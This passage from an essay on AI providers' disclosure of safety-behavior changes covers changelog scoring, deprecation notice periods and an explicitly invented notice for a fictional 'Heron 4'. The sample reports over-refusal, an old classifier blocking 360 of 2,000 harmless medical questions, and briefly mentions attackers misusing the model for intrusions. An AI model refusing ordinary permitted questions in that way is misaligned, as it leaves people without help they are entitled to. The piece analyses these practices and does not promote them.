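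A company can earn the changelog point without reporting any change in what its model refuses. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, which contains OpenAI's answers and the researchers' scores, awards this point for a record of "new features, fixes, or performance improvements" for each version. The researchers' example of a good entry describes a higher score on a math test. OpenAI received the point after writing that it updated its release notes "whenever we ship a new snapshot," but the notes had no entry for the faulty o4-mini snapshot until OpenAI withdrew it.

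*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) originally set a broader standard, which called for a clear description of each change to the model and a guarantee that a fixed version would stay the same. A company could still have met both requirements without disclosing that it had added a new classifier around an unchanged model.

Companies leave out test results more often than any other field. Wan and colleagues found that only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published evaluations of how well their safeguards worked, and that no company released the code and prompts needed to repeat such evaluations.

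OpenAI's more recent changelog entries vary in how much they disclose. In September 2026, after fixing a bug in how two GPT-6 models processed images, OpenAI recommended that affected customers rerun their evaluations. That month it also told developers moving to GPT-6 Astra that a new monitoring system could stop an agent's conversation for review, though the entry did not estimate how often this would happen by mistake. But when OpenAI updated chat-latest on October 7, it again did not describe what had changed.

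Companies are much more precise about retiring models. OpenAI's *Deprecations* promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months for specialized variants, such as the chat aliases. Preview models may get only about two weeks. OpenAI emails customers who are using a model and says they need the time to evaluate replacements, test their applications and finish switching. A newer version of the page lists the date of each notice beside the shutdown date, so anyone can check how much warning customers got.

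In 2025, Microsoft promised at least 60 days' notice before retiring a generally available model from its Azure service. It now sets each model's retirement date at launch, 18 months ahead, and keeps the old model running alongside its replacement so that customers can compare them. Both companies reserve the right to retire a model sooner for safety, security or compliance reasons. They could make the same exception for urgent tightenings.

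A change in safety behavior requires some of the same testing as a model retirement, but six months' notice would usually be too long. A developer doesn't have to rebuild an application because a classifier now treats one subject differently. Two to four weeks would be enough for most developers and administrators, unless the delay would cause more harm than the notice prevents. Hospitals and schools would often need the option to keep the old limit longer.

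The contracts Facchini examined do not guarantee even that. A large customer could negotiate a clause that lists the topics it depends on and requires notice before the provider changes how the model handles them. For a hospital, these might include drug doses and self-harm. The customer, not the provider, would then decide which changes are material. Small developers seldom have the bargaining power to get such a clause, and people using a chatbot have none, so both groups depend on the notices the provider publishes for everyone.

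### A sample notice

Suppose an AI company offers a model called Heron 4, whose classifiers send restricted requests to the weaker Heron 3. The company plans to relax its medical limits and has just discovered that attackers are using Heron 4 to break into computers. It could send developers the following notice, in which all details are invented.

> We are loosening Heron 4's medical limits on February 1, 2027, and tightening its cybersecurity limits today, January 11. From February 1, Heron 4 will answer questions about drug doses and interactions that our medical classifier now sends to Heron 3, because the old rules blocked too many ordinary questions. It will still refuse to help anyone plan an overdose. We tested the old and new classifiers on the same requests, which outside doctors had labeled harmless or harmful. The old classifier blocked 360 of 2,000 harmless requests, and the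 new one blocked 80. The old classifier let through 5 of 500 harmful requests, and the new one let through 8. Users can keep the old limits until at least August 1 by choosing "strict" under medical settings. From today, Heron 4 will no longer write code that exploits software flaws. We made this change without advance notice because attackers were using this ability. Some legitimate security work will also go to Heron 3, but security teams can apply for an exemption. We will publish test results for both kinds of error by January 25. Both changes apply to heron-4, heron-4-latest and the Heron app. We changed the classifiers, not the model's weights. We are withholding the classifiers' exact boundaries and details of the attacks.

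The company gives three weeks' notice of the medical change, which should be enough for most developers. A hospital whose safety committee meets monthly might miss the deadline, but it could choose the strict setting on the first day and review the change later.

In a test with 500 harmful requests, the new classifier let through three more than the old one. That difference could be chance, but with so few requests, the true share of harmful requests that get through could also have risen by one or two percentage points. The hospital might ask for a larger test before it accepts the looser limits.

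People who use the Heron app need much less detail. On February 1, the company could show them a message saying that Heron now answers more questions about medicines and that they should check doses with a pharmacist. The message could link to the full notice. A developer who has built a health app on Heron 4 would have to write a similar message for that app's users.
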